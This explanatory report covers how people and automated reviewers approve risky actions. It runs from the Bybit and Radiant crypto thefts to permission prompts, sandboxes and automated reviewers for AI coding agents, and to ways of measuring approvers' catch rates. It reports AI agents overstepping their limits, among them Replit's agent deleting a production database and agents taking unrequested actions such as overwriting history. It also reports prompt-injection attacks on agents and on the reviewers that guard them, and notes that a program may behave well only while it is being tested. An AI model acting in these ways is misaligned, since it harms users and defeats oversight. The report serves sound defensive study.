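The attackers broke into Safe. Safe traced the break-in to 4 February, when one of its developers downloaded a malicious project disguised as a stock investment simulator, according to a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). Developers working on Safe's cloud servers had to log in every 12 hours with more than a password, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. The attackers got round this by taking over sessions the developer had already opened, and they matched their working hours to the developer's. Their code was on Safe's website from 19 to 21 February. The Block's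 *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, whose interim report Bybit released, also concluded that the attackers had apparently compromised a Safe developer's machine.

On 21 February, Bybit started a scheduled transfer from the cold wallet to a hot wallet, which is connected to the internet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out from the malicious code what the website did next:

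1. It checked whether the wallet belonged to Bybit. For everybody else, the site worked normally.
2. It kept a copy of the transfer that the signer had reviewed.
3. It replaced the transfer with the attackers' transaction and sent that to be signed.
4. Once the signer had approved, it put the original transfer back and attached the new signature to it, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.

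The attackers' transaction changed the wallet's rules without moving any money. A Safe wallet is a small program on the Ethereum network that stores the address of a second program containing its rules, including how many signatures it needs. The transaction made the wallet run the attackers' code with the wallet's own authority, and that code replaced the stored address with the address of a program they had written. The attackers had named the instruction "transfer", so it would have looked like a payment of zero tokens to anyone who decoded it. Once their program set the rules, they emptied the wallet without needing another signature.

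The same day, Bybit (2025) announced that it had lost more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

### What failed at Bybit

Zhou said afterwards that he had checked the web address and that the site showed the correct transfer, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. Both statements fit the forensic findings. The site was really Safe's, so none of the tests for a lookalike would have helped, but it did not show what the signature would authorise. The first of the six conditions, a genuine screen, therefore failed for all three signers at once.

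The action that ran was different from the one shown on the website, so the third condition failed too. The cryptography worked correctly, tying each signature to one exact transaction. The substitution happened before signing, between the web page and the signing device.

The signers had a chance to notice the problem on their hardware wallets. Zhou said he hadn't checked the transaction on his wallet's screen, so the fourth condition, that the person looked, failed for at least one signer. Looking might not have been enough, though, because some devices could show only a meaningless code for this kind of request, according to Rivas and colleagues. A better device, which they tried for comparison, showed the separate fields, but the important field was a long string of characters. The clearest sign was that a field called "operation" had changed from 0 to 1. Bybit had made a legitimate transfer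 with that field set to 1 in January, so an attentive signer who remembered it could have accepted the new one. The fifth condition, that the person can judge the request, therefore failed as well.

The second and sixth conditions, that the click is the person's own and that refusing is a real option, seem to have held. Authorised people pressed the buttons themselves, and there is no sign in the accounts that they couldn't have refused.

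A simple automatic check would probably have exposed the swap. After the first signature, the website sent Safe's server the original transfer with a signature for a different transaction, and the server apparently accepted the pair. Safe has since made the server compare the two and reject any mismatch. Rivas and colleagues add that Bybit could have run its own service to test each transaction against fixed rules before it went to the network. A rule that this wallet may only send ether to Bybit's hot wallet would have blocked the theft regardless of what the signers saw.

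### Radiant, Arup and Binance

Four months before the Bybit theft, attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project, without tampering with a shared website. Instead, they infected several developers' computers. According to CertiK, they got in by posing as a former contractor and sending a file over Telegram. The malware displayed a genuine transaction in the wallet's web page while sending a malicious one to the hardware wallet, according to Halborn's *Explained the Radiant Capital Hack October 2024*. Transactions sometimes failed for innocent reasons, so a failure during the attack gave the signers no cause for alarm. The team had also simulated the transactions in advance, but the simulations presumably tested the genuine ones shown on the screen, not the ones the devices signed.

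Each Radiant signer had a separate computer, but the computers were less independent than they looked because the same kind of malware worked on all the infected machines. The attackers also didn't need to infect everyone. Eleven people could sign, which Halborn points out gave the attackers more targets. A larger pool of approvers makes it easier to find someone when an approval is urgent, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to find enough people to deceive. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) groups both thefts with the July 2024 theft of $230 million from the exchange WazirX, in which attackers also manipulated what people saw when they signed.

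In early 2024, fraudsters used a faked video call, with no signing device involved, to steal about HK$200 million (US$25 million) from Arup, a British engineering company. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a confidential transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call and saw faked versions of the financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers and discovered the fraud only after contacting the head office.

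The employee looked for confirmation outside the original message, as security advice often recommends. But the fraudsters had arranged the call, so it was no more independent than the message. The several familiar faces on it were in effect one source, so their agreement made the request more convincing but no more likely to be genuine.

Automated approvers can also share a weakness. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft so far according to Deutscher (2026) in *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist*. Exchanges let their hot wallets pay out without a person's approval because customers expect their money quickly. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, reports that nobody stole Binance's keys and that its own systems signed the attackers' transactions. Syed, Khan and Akrama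 (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, warn that splitting a signing key among several machines doesn't prevent such a theft if every machine trusts the same compromised approval service. They caution that Binance's early account of the attack is incomplete.

### Readable signing

A hardware wallet's own screen is a trusted path, but at Bybit it would have shown text that hardly anyone could interpret. Approving such text is called blind signing. With clear signing, the device decodes the transaction and shows its effect in words, such as "Send 5 ether to Bybit's hot wallet".

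Ethereum's EIP-712 standard labels the parts of a message so a wallet can list them. These labels are enough for a simple payment, but they didn't help much at Bybit because one labelled part contained a further instruction that the wallet couldn't decode. No device could have predicted everything the attackers' unfamiliar program would do, but it could have displayed a general warning, such as "This lets unknown code take control of your wallet", to clearly distinguish the request from a routine transfer.

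Wallets can decode more transactions if each program on the network has a published file that specifies how wallets should word its instructions. Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, proposed a common format for these files, ERC-7730, in 2024. The format helps only when someone has written a file for the program and the wallet can read it. Someone other than the program's author must also review the file, because otherwise the requester could again write the text that the approver sees.

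At the start of 2026, wallets still didn't show every request in readable form. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, report that most popular wallets show amounts, addresses and currency symbols but display complicated requests as raw data. Some newer wallets add warnings without fully explaining what the request does. Rivas and colleagues found in 2025 that only some hardware wallets could display the labelled format.

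Qin and Duan showed 30 people, most of them experienced, imitations of screens from MetaMask, a popular software wallet. The participants said they would sign 43.3% of the time for an ordinary spending permission, and 40% of the time both for a permission with no spending limit and for a phishing request. The sample is too small for these differences to mean much, but the similar rates suggest that agreement to sign was almost no evidence that a request was safe. In a separate survey of 50 people, 32% said they relied on data they could verify, while 64% mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, a habit that would have led a signer to trust Safe's website.

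The researchers then built a tool that explains requests in plain language and tested it on 128 people. Those who used it spotted risky signatures more accurately than those who used an ordinary wallet, and found the task less demanding. This is encouraging, but the explanations have to come from a system the attacker can't tamper with. An explanation on Safe's altered website would have described a different transaction from the one the signers were approving.

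### Repeated sign-in prompts and number matching

Many companies use a phone as a second channel when staff log in. After someone enters the right password, an app on the employee's phone shows a request to approve the sign-in. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these requests again and again until the employee accepts one by mistake or to make them stop. In 2022, an attacker repeatedly tried to log in as an Uber contractor. According to Uber, the contractor rejected the first requests but eventually accepted one.

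Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request the first time they get one. At that rate, an attacker with 100 employees' passwords could expect about one acceptance by sending each employee one request.

Number matching replaces the single tap with a number that the sign-in screen displays and the employee has to type into the app. If an attacker started the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the employee can't see it. In 2022, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised organisations to adopt number matching if they couldn't yet move to phishing-resistant methods such as security keys. Microsoft made it compulsory for approval prompts in its own app in 2023.

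How much protection number matching gives depends on how the user enters the number. Some apps offer three numbers to choose from instead of a box to type in. A person who taps one at random to get rid of the prompt has a one in three chance of letting the attacker in, and an 87% chance of doing so at least once in five prompts. If the person has to type a two-digit number and guesses at random, the chance over five prompts is about 5%.

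Typing the right number proves only that the person saw it or heard it from someone who had, not that they started the login. An attacker can phone, claim to be from the IT department and read out the number. A fake login page can also pass the password to the real site as the victim types it and show the victim the number that the site returns. The victim then copies the number into the app and lets the attacker in. A security key would stop the fake page because the key checks the web address itself.

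The number also contains no information about what the person is approving. Unlike a payment code linked to an amount and a payee, a random number works equally well for harmful and harmless actions. For an agent's approval request, number matching could prevent accidental taps but couldn't reveal a hidden recipient.

It is hard to find good public measurements of how much number matching reduces successful attacks. Microsoft's 1% figure is for the simple prompt that number matching replaced. The argument for number matching is mainly based on how it works, which is convincing for accidental approvals but not for people whom an attacker is actively deceiving.

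### Choosing a real second channel

A second channel is useful if an attacker who controls the first would need a substantially different attack to control the second. To test this, a designer can list everything an approval depends on in each channel, such as the screen, the software that supplies its text, the network, the login accounts and the people who can change any of these. An attacker who compromises anything on both lists can defeat both channels at once.

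**Another device** protects against malware on the first one if it receives the action directly and generates its own display text from it. If the phone shows text that the laptop sent, the two screens will always agree. CertiK recommends using a separate device to calculate a short code from the transaction, which the signer compares with the code on the hardware wallet. At Bybit, the codes wouldn't have matched if the second device had calculated its code from the transfer the signers intended. Kodathala and colleagues' experiments couldn't measure this protection because none of their attacks tampered with the computer's display.

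The simplest remedy for Arup would have been a second channel. The employee could have called the financial officer on a number from the company's directory. Such a call helps because the approver chooses the channel, using contact details that didn't come with the request. Software can follow the same principle. In Syed and colleagues' design, the customer's confirmed instruction goes straight to the machines that control signing, without passing through the service that builds the transaction. Those machines decode the transaction themselves and compare it with the instruction. The researchers have tested only a simplified program on invented records. It rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. When they gave the attacker control over the source of the instructions, bad requests got through, though a separate spending limit still capped the loss.

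**Another organisation** can offer the most independence, since its staff, computers and managers are all different. But Safe was also a separate organisation, and the attackers got in because Bybit depended on its website. An outside company adds protection when it can inspect and refuse a request, but if it only supplies the screen that everyone reads, it adds another place to attack. Syed and colleagues also warn that shared administrator accounts or recovery codes can make separate services fail together, so who can log in to both organisations' systems matters more than the contract between them.

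**A waiting period** delays an approved action, perhaps by a day, while someone with the right to cancel it gets an independent notice of what is about to happen. *Radiant Capital's $50M Mistake* (Niq, 2025) recommends such delays for critical changes to programs that hold cryptocurrency. Niq writes for a company that sells hardware wallets, but the advice fits what happened at Bybit, where the finance chief called Zhou about the theft thirty minutes after Zhou had signed. Bybit rarely needed to replace the program that controlled its wallet, so a one-day delay on that kind of change would have caused very little disruption, and routine transfers could have gone through as usual.

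The delay only works if the pending action can't alter whatever enforces it. If the rule had been part of the wallet program that the attackers replaced, they might have removed it too. The notice also has to describe the real action, because a second message about a routine transfer would only have reassured people.

Cancelling should be easier than approving. One person can be allowed to stop an action that three people had to approve, since a mistaken or malicious cancellation usually does no worse than cause a delay. But that person shouldn't gain any power to move the money. Syed and colleagues make the same point about emergency controls, which can otherwise give an attacker another way to take the funds. A waiting period doesn't work for an action that has to happen at once, and fraudsters know this, so requesters shouldn't be able to skip it by calling the action urgent.

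## Choosing which actions to put to a person

A waiting period or a second approver suits only a few actions, because most work can't wait a day or take up two people's time. Even a single approval takes some of a person's attention, and repeated prompts leave less for later requests. A designer therefore has to decide which actions most need that attention.

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, c the approver's catch rate and f the false-refusal rate. Let L be the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, W the cost of refusing a harmless one and T the cost of the time the question takes. Asking is worthwhile when

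p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × W + T.

In the earlier case, one request in a thousand is harmful, each question takes ten seconds, and the harm takes five minutes to repair. If approvers catch 20% of the harmful requests and refuse no harmless ones, each question saves an average of 0.06 seconds, far less than the ten seconds it takes. If the harm destroys a month's work, each question saves almost two minutes on average. Asking is slightly less worthwhile than this suggests, because the formula leaves out how each question affects the approver's attention to later ones.

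The harm a bad action would do depends mainly on whether someone can undo it and how far its effects reach. How much more often an approver refuses bad requests than good ones depends on how well they can judge the request. An approver who can't tell good requests from bad refuses both equally often, so asking them achieves little, however serious the harm.

### What people approve and what they switch off

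Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 production agent systems had runtime approval and 16 let users set limits, such as which folders an agent may use. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve prompts carelessly, though they may well do so. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a careful approver who refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones approves about 97% overall. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random also approves 97%, but lets through almost ten harmful actions per thousand prompts, compared with one for the careful approver. To tell them apart, an auditor has to know which prompts they refused.

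The figures for switched-off prompts are also mixed. Anthropic's 62% combines people who have used the mode that skips permission checks with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, which may have been sensible if the command only ran tests. It is more worrying that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Anthropic also reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have rules that permit nearly as much, such as one allowing any Python program. Many of these users probably wanted fewer interruptions and had no narrower way to get them.

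### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code's sandbox, for example, lets commands write only to the folder where the agent started and its subfolders. The limit applies to every command without requiring the user's attention, and it holds even if an attacker has hijacked the agent, as long as the sandbox has no flaw.

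Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability and work that needs the network breaks the isolation. A sandbox can also allow too much access. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which Wang and colleagues trace to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, which may include everything the user cares about in a project.

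A designer can combine the two methods by letting the agent work freely inside the sandbox and having it ask for approval only when it needs to leave. OpenAI's Codex works this way. In its Auto-review mode, a second agent answers the approval requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

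### Actions that can be undone

Software that can restore the previous state can run an action first and let someone judge the result, as YoloFS does by holding file changes for review. This helps with commands whose text doesn't reveal what they do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command for clearing out old build files and rebuilding a program. It deletes only those files in one project, but deletes the source code and its whole history in another whose instructions define "clean" differently.

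The Caper system saves a snapshot, runs the agent's command with the network disconnected and lists what changed. A language model compares the list with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that damaged files, and paired each with a safe task that used the same command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe ones. Without the list of effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer in Claude Code, with both running on the same OpenAI model, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. This comparison shows how much a reviewer misses when it is given only the text of a command, but it doesn't measure Anthropic's product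 as sold, which uses a different model.

Nobody has tested whether people benefit as much from such a list. The method also can't undo anything that has left the computer. On a second set of tasks, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no approval (21.2% against 19.7%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to passwords and keys that the agent had already sent. Caper avoids the problem by cutting off the network, so it can't try out an email or a payment. A malicious program might detect the test and behave well until it is over.

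### Standing permissions with narrow limits

A standing permission lets one decision cover many later actions, but it often covers too many, as when Codex offers to stop asking about `sed -i`.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which offers users narrower choices. ConLeash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. A new action runs without a prompt only if an earlier permission covers it in all four respects. For example, if a user allows searches throughout the sales folder, ConLeash prompts them again when the agent tries to search the home folder. Users can also write rules that override any permission, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

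In a test with 16 people, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with an ordinary prompt that covered a whole tool. Earlier permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's actions, so those actions needed no new prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and the other had no preference. The test is small, and these results don't measure how many harmful requests people refused.

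The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. Ordinary "always allow" settings flagged none, and Claude Code's automated reviewer flagged 6. This comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to count the 291 actions, and many of those actions may have been harmless. ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each action, so it can misclassify some, and it can't yet express a permission that lasts only for today.

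Rules that people write in advance did worse in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. A second answered only the requests that a model passed on. A third started by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

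The third group, which wrote rules, stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve every action and 54% for the group with the model. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Writing rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but it didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included.

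The size of the gap is uncertain because Yan added extra participants to the third group after the random assignment, and nobody's own money or messages were at risk. The contrast with ConLeash probably has more to do with how broad the permissions were. "Ask" is a sensible answer for a category as wide as spending money, whereas people can easily give permanent approval for searches of one folder. Offering a narrow permission when a real request comes up therefore looks better than asking people to write general rules beforehand.

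Standing permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues found that only two systems offered any way to narrow an agent's permissions again. A designer can address this by making each permission expire when the task ends.

### Approving a whole plan

Asking people to approve a plan replaces dozens of small questions with one, asked while they are thinking about the task. They can also usually answer it, because a plan concerns what they want rather than what a command does. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans.

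A plan is only the agent's description of what it intends to do, and approving it doesn't bind the agent unless other software enforces it. The agent may also discover things during the work that neither it nor the person expected. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints in the middle of a task to a single confirmation at the end.

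Writing limits into the plan seems to help with agents that haven't been hijacked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios that measured how often coding agents took actions nobody had requested. Removing the sentence that stated the agent's authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. A hijacked agent could ignore that sentence, so the stronger design turns the approved plan into narrow permissions. For example, a plan to send the weekly report to the manager would permit only that recipient, and adding a blind copy would require the person's approval.

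### Automated reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For riskier actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve a bad action, and the experiments with trusted approval cards also support leaving such text out. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

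In Anthropic's test, the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 dangerous commands that the reviewer would have allowed. The reviewer's performance didn't decline over a session.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode. If they switch to manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods worked equally well.

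Two outside companies tested the reviewer for Anthropic by attacking it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the reviewer, and its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld other attacks, and the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had used.

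Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. But a reviewer can clearly help a model that is easier to hijack. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer.

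### What automated reviewers miss

Anthropic's reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, which was 11% of them. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it was about six times as likely to allow a harmless action as a harmful one.

The reviewer did much worse on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code instructions with a clear purpose but an unclear target or level of risk. Of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, 81.0% got through, partly because the agent made many of its changes by editing project files, which the reviewer never checks. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. It therefore allowed both kinds about equally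 often, so its approval was almost no evidence that an action was authorised. These rates don't describe ordinary use today, because the tasks were designed to be hard and Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since the test in April 2026.

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. He worries more about prompt injection and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals the user's data. Each command looks routine, and Willison doubts any version of auto mode could stop this. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

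Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers in its study caught little, but they were answering a stream of prompts about code that wasn't theirs. An engineer who examines one planned change to a system they run is in a better position, although the study didn't test that.

The reviewer's mistakes also suggest where a person can help most. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hadn't necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. Wang and colleagues argue that better models won't fully solve this, because only the user has the missing information. A system could therefore block actions that are dangerous whatever the user wants, and ask the user about other clearly dangerous actions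 when it can't tell whether they want them.

Asking a person to approve an action doesn't guarantee a good decision. The model in Yan's study passed all seven unrequested actions on to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Participants may have wanted some of these actions, since 84% agreed to a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 43% let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require.

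### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

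High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can get a loan. An agent that ranks CVs would probably count, while one that tidies a programmer's files normally wouldn't. For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Otherwise it doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't set a minimum share of bad actions that reviewers must catch.

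These duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The wording on automation bias gives designers a reason to do more than add an "approve" button, because an overseer who accepts everything the system proposes isn't overseeing it effectively.

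### Ten actions sorted

The table applies the three questions from the start of this section to an office worker's agent that can also write code.

| Action | Can it be undone? | How far does it reach? | Can the user judge it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file in the project | Nothing to undo | This computer | Yes | Allow |
| Edit a project file after saving a copy | Yes | One folder | Yes, from the text before and after | Allow, and show all changes at the end |
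| Run the project's build script | Yes, in a snapshot | The sandbox | Poorly | Run without network access and check the effects |
| Install a package the project already lists | Mostly | The sandbox and one download site | Poorly | Use an automated reviewer and keep passwords out of the sandbox |
| Send the weekly report to the manager | No | One known person | Yes | Ask once, then offer a permission for this report and recipient |
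| Send the report to a new outside address | No | Outside the company | Yes, if the card shows the address | Ask every time and have the user type the address |
| Delete old branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store | Sometimes | Colleagues | Yes, if the card names each branch | Ask, with the full list |
| Pay 5,000 to a new supplier | Rarely | The company's money | Yes, against the invoice | Ask on a separate device and require a second approver |
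| Delete rows from a live customer database | Only from a backup | Customers | Only if they know the database | Ask the person responsible for it, and add a delay |
| Run an unknown program with network access and passwords within reach | No | Everything the passwords open | No | Block, and offer to run it in a sandbox |

The first four actions probably make up most of a coding agent's work, and none of them requires asking the user. The user can't judge the build script or the unknown program, but the sandbox limits the damage the script can do. For the unknown program, a prompt would only shift the blame to the user, who couldn't answer it well.

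The two emails use the same tool and the same file, so a permission to "send email" would apply equally to both. The example of deleting branches comes from Anthropic's incident log, where a user asked an agent to clean up old branches and may have meant only those on their own computer. A list of the branch names lets the user see the misunderstanding immediately.

Harm can also build up over several of these actions, as it did with the invoices. The table allows an agent to edit project files, so it could add harmful code to one and then run that code with the build script. The standing permission for the weekly report should lapse whenever the report uses a file for the first time, in case that file is confidential.

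## Measuring how often approvers stop a bad request

Sorting actions this way sends people fewer requests, but it doesn't show whether they refuse the bad ones. Most organisations log every answer, but they can't use the log to judge their approvers because it doesn't record which requests were harmful.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One approver refuses 13.6% of those, as Claude Code's testers did, and another refuses 89%, as Anthropic's automated reviewer did. If both refuse 3% of the harmless requests, the first approves 96.9% of all requests and the second 96.1%, so their logs look almost the same.

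A log can show a change in reviewers' behaviour. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The researchers think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload. They can't tell whether reviewers accepted more faulty code, because nobody knew which submissions were faulty.

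In a seeded test, the tester mixes harmless versions of known bad requests with real requests and counts how many of the bad ones the approver refuses. *Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests similar "mystery shopping exercises" for people who review AI decisions. These exercises use deliberately misleading information to check that the review is meaningful.

### Running the test

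1. **Choose several kinds of realistic bad request.** scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands. They missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that overstepped the agent's task, such as reading stored passwords. The most-missed command, `npm run analyze`, got through 64.7% of the time. It ran a harmful script, which the game displayed just above the prompt. A test that used only destructive commands would make these players look much more reliable than they were.

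2. **Add harmless requests that look suspicious.** These measure the false-refusal rate. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight families of attack alongside 11 harmless "near misses". For the email with a hidden copy to an attacker, a near miss might be a copy to an assistant whom the user had asked to include. Without such requests, someone who refuses everything gets a perfect score. In the browser game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

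3. **Make approval harmless.** In Anthropic's study, only the text of the prompt changed. With a trusted card, that method would require test software that can write false text on a screen people are supposed to trust. It is safer to put an invented action in the queue, let the card display it as usual, and have the gateway discard it whatever the answer.

4. **Place the requests at random points, about as often as real ones occur.** Performance may change during a session, but the evidence from airport screening is mixed. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018) describes a study in which screeners with a high workload got worse after ten minutes. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no decline over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks.

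5. **Record each answer, the time it took and its place in the session.** Requests that nobody answers need their own count, because ignoring a request isn't the same as spotting a problem. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long test with fake phishing emails, staff on holiday left many messages unopened. That lowers the failure rate without anyone having detected anything.

This procedure measures how people respond to a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully. False text on a genuine screen needs a separate test, because approvers can catch it only by comparing the screen with another source. For that test, the tester has to leave the true details where approvers are supposed to look, such as on a second device.

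An imitated screen needs another test, such as showing a copy of the approval card inside the agent's chat window, where genuine requests never appear, and counting how many people close or report it. If the copy asks for a password, the software should record only that someone typed one, not the password itself. The tester should report the three catch rates separately, because an average could hide a complete failure on one.

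### From catch rate to remaining risk

Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-refusal rate. The harmful share among approved requests is

p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table applies this to the two approvers above.

| | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved, out of 10 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Harmless requests approved, out of 990 | 960.3 | 960.3 |
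| Harmful share before approval | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Harmful share after approval | 0.89% | 0.11% |
| Harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped | 22 | 3 |

The first approver removes only about a tenth of the risk and refuses 22 harmless requests for every harmful one.

These results rest on several assumptions. The 1% is invented, since nobody has published how often real requests are harmful. The 3% is the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts of all kinds, applied here to harmless prompts and to both approvers. Using the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for its reviewer in an earlier test would still leave the last harmful share at 0.11%, so this choice has little effect on the remaining risk. The calculation also treats all harm as equally serious. The most important assumption, and the hardest to check, is that the test commands were as easy to recognise as real harmful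 requests.

Giving two approvers the same seeded requests also shows whether they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's testers did worst on the dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, refusing only 6 of 116, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from the reviewer's 89.0% to only 89.6%.

### How many trials are enough

The testers' catch rate was 13.6% (143 of 1,053), with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

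A perfect result on a small test can be misleading. An approver who misses 5% of bad requests has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row, so no misses in 60 trials is compatible with a miss rate near 5%. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 3/n. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 such trials.

Measuring the false-refusal rate also takes many trials. Hossain and colleagues had 120 answers to harmless requests for each screen. They still couldn't rule out that approvals of these requests fell by up to 10.9 percentage points because the facts were organised around the consequence instead of listed in time order.

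Placing bad requests at a natural rate makes the test slow. At one seeded request in every thousand, a person who answers 50 requests a day would need 1,200 working days to see 60 of them. A hundred people would see 60 between them in 12 days. The test is therefore better suited to judging a screen or a team than an individual, because ranking people on a few tests each would mostly reward luck. If everyone on a team catches 80% of bad requests and each person is tested on ten, about one in eight will catch six or fewer and one in nine will catch all ten.

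Testers can get results faster by including more bad requests, but this changes how people behave. Buser and colleagues found that screeners' threshold for calling something a threat shifted with how often threats appeared. In the browser game, about 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught 66% of them. In Yan's study, where the share was similar, people asked to approve every action stopped about 60% of the unrequested ones. Participants in Anthropic's test saw one dangerous command in a whole session and caught it far less often. The three tests differ in other ways, but a catch rate from a test with many threats probably overstates how often people catch threats in ordinary work.

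### False threats in airport X-rays

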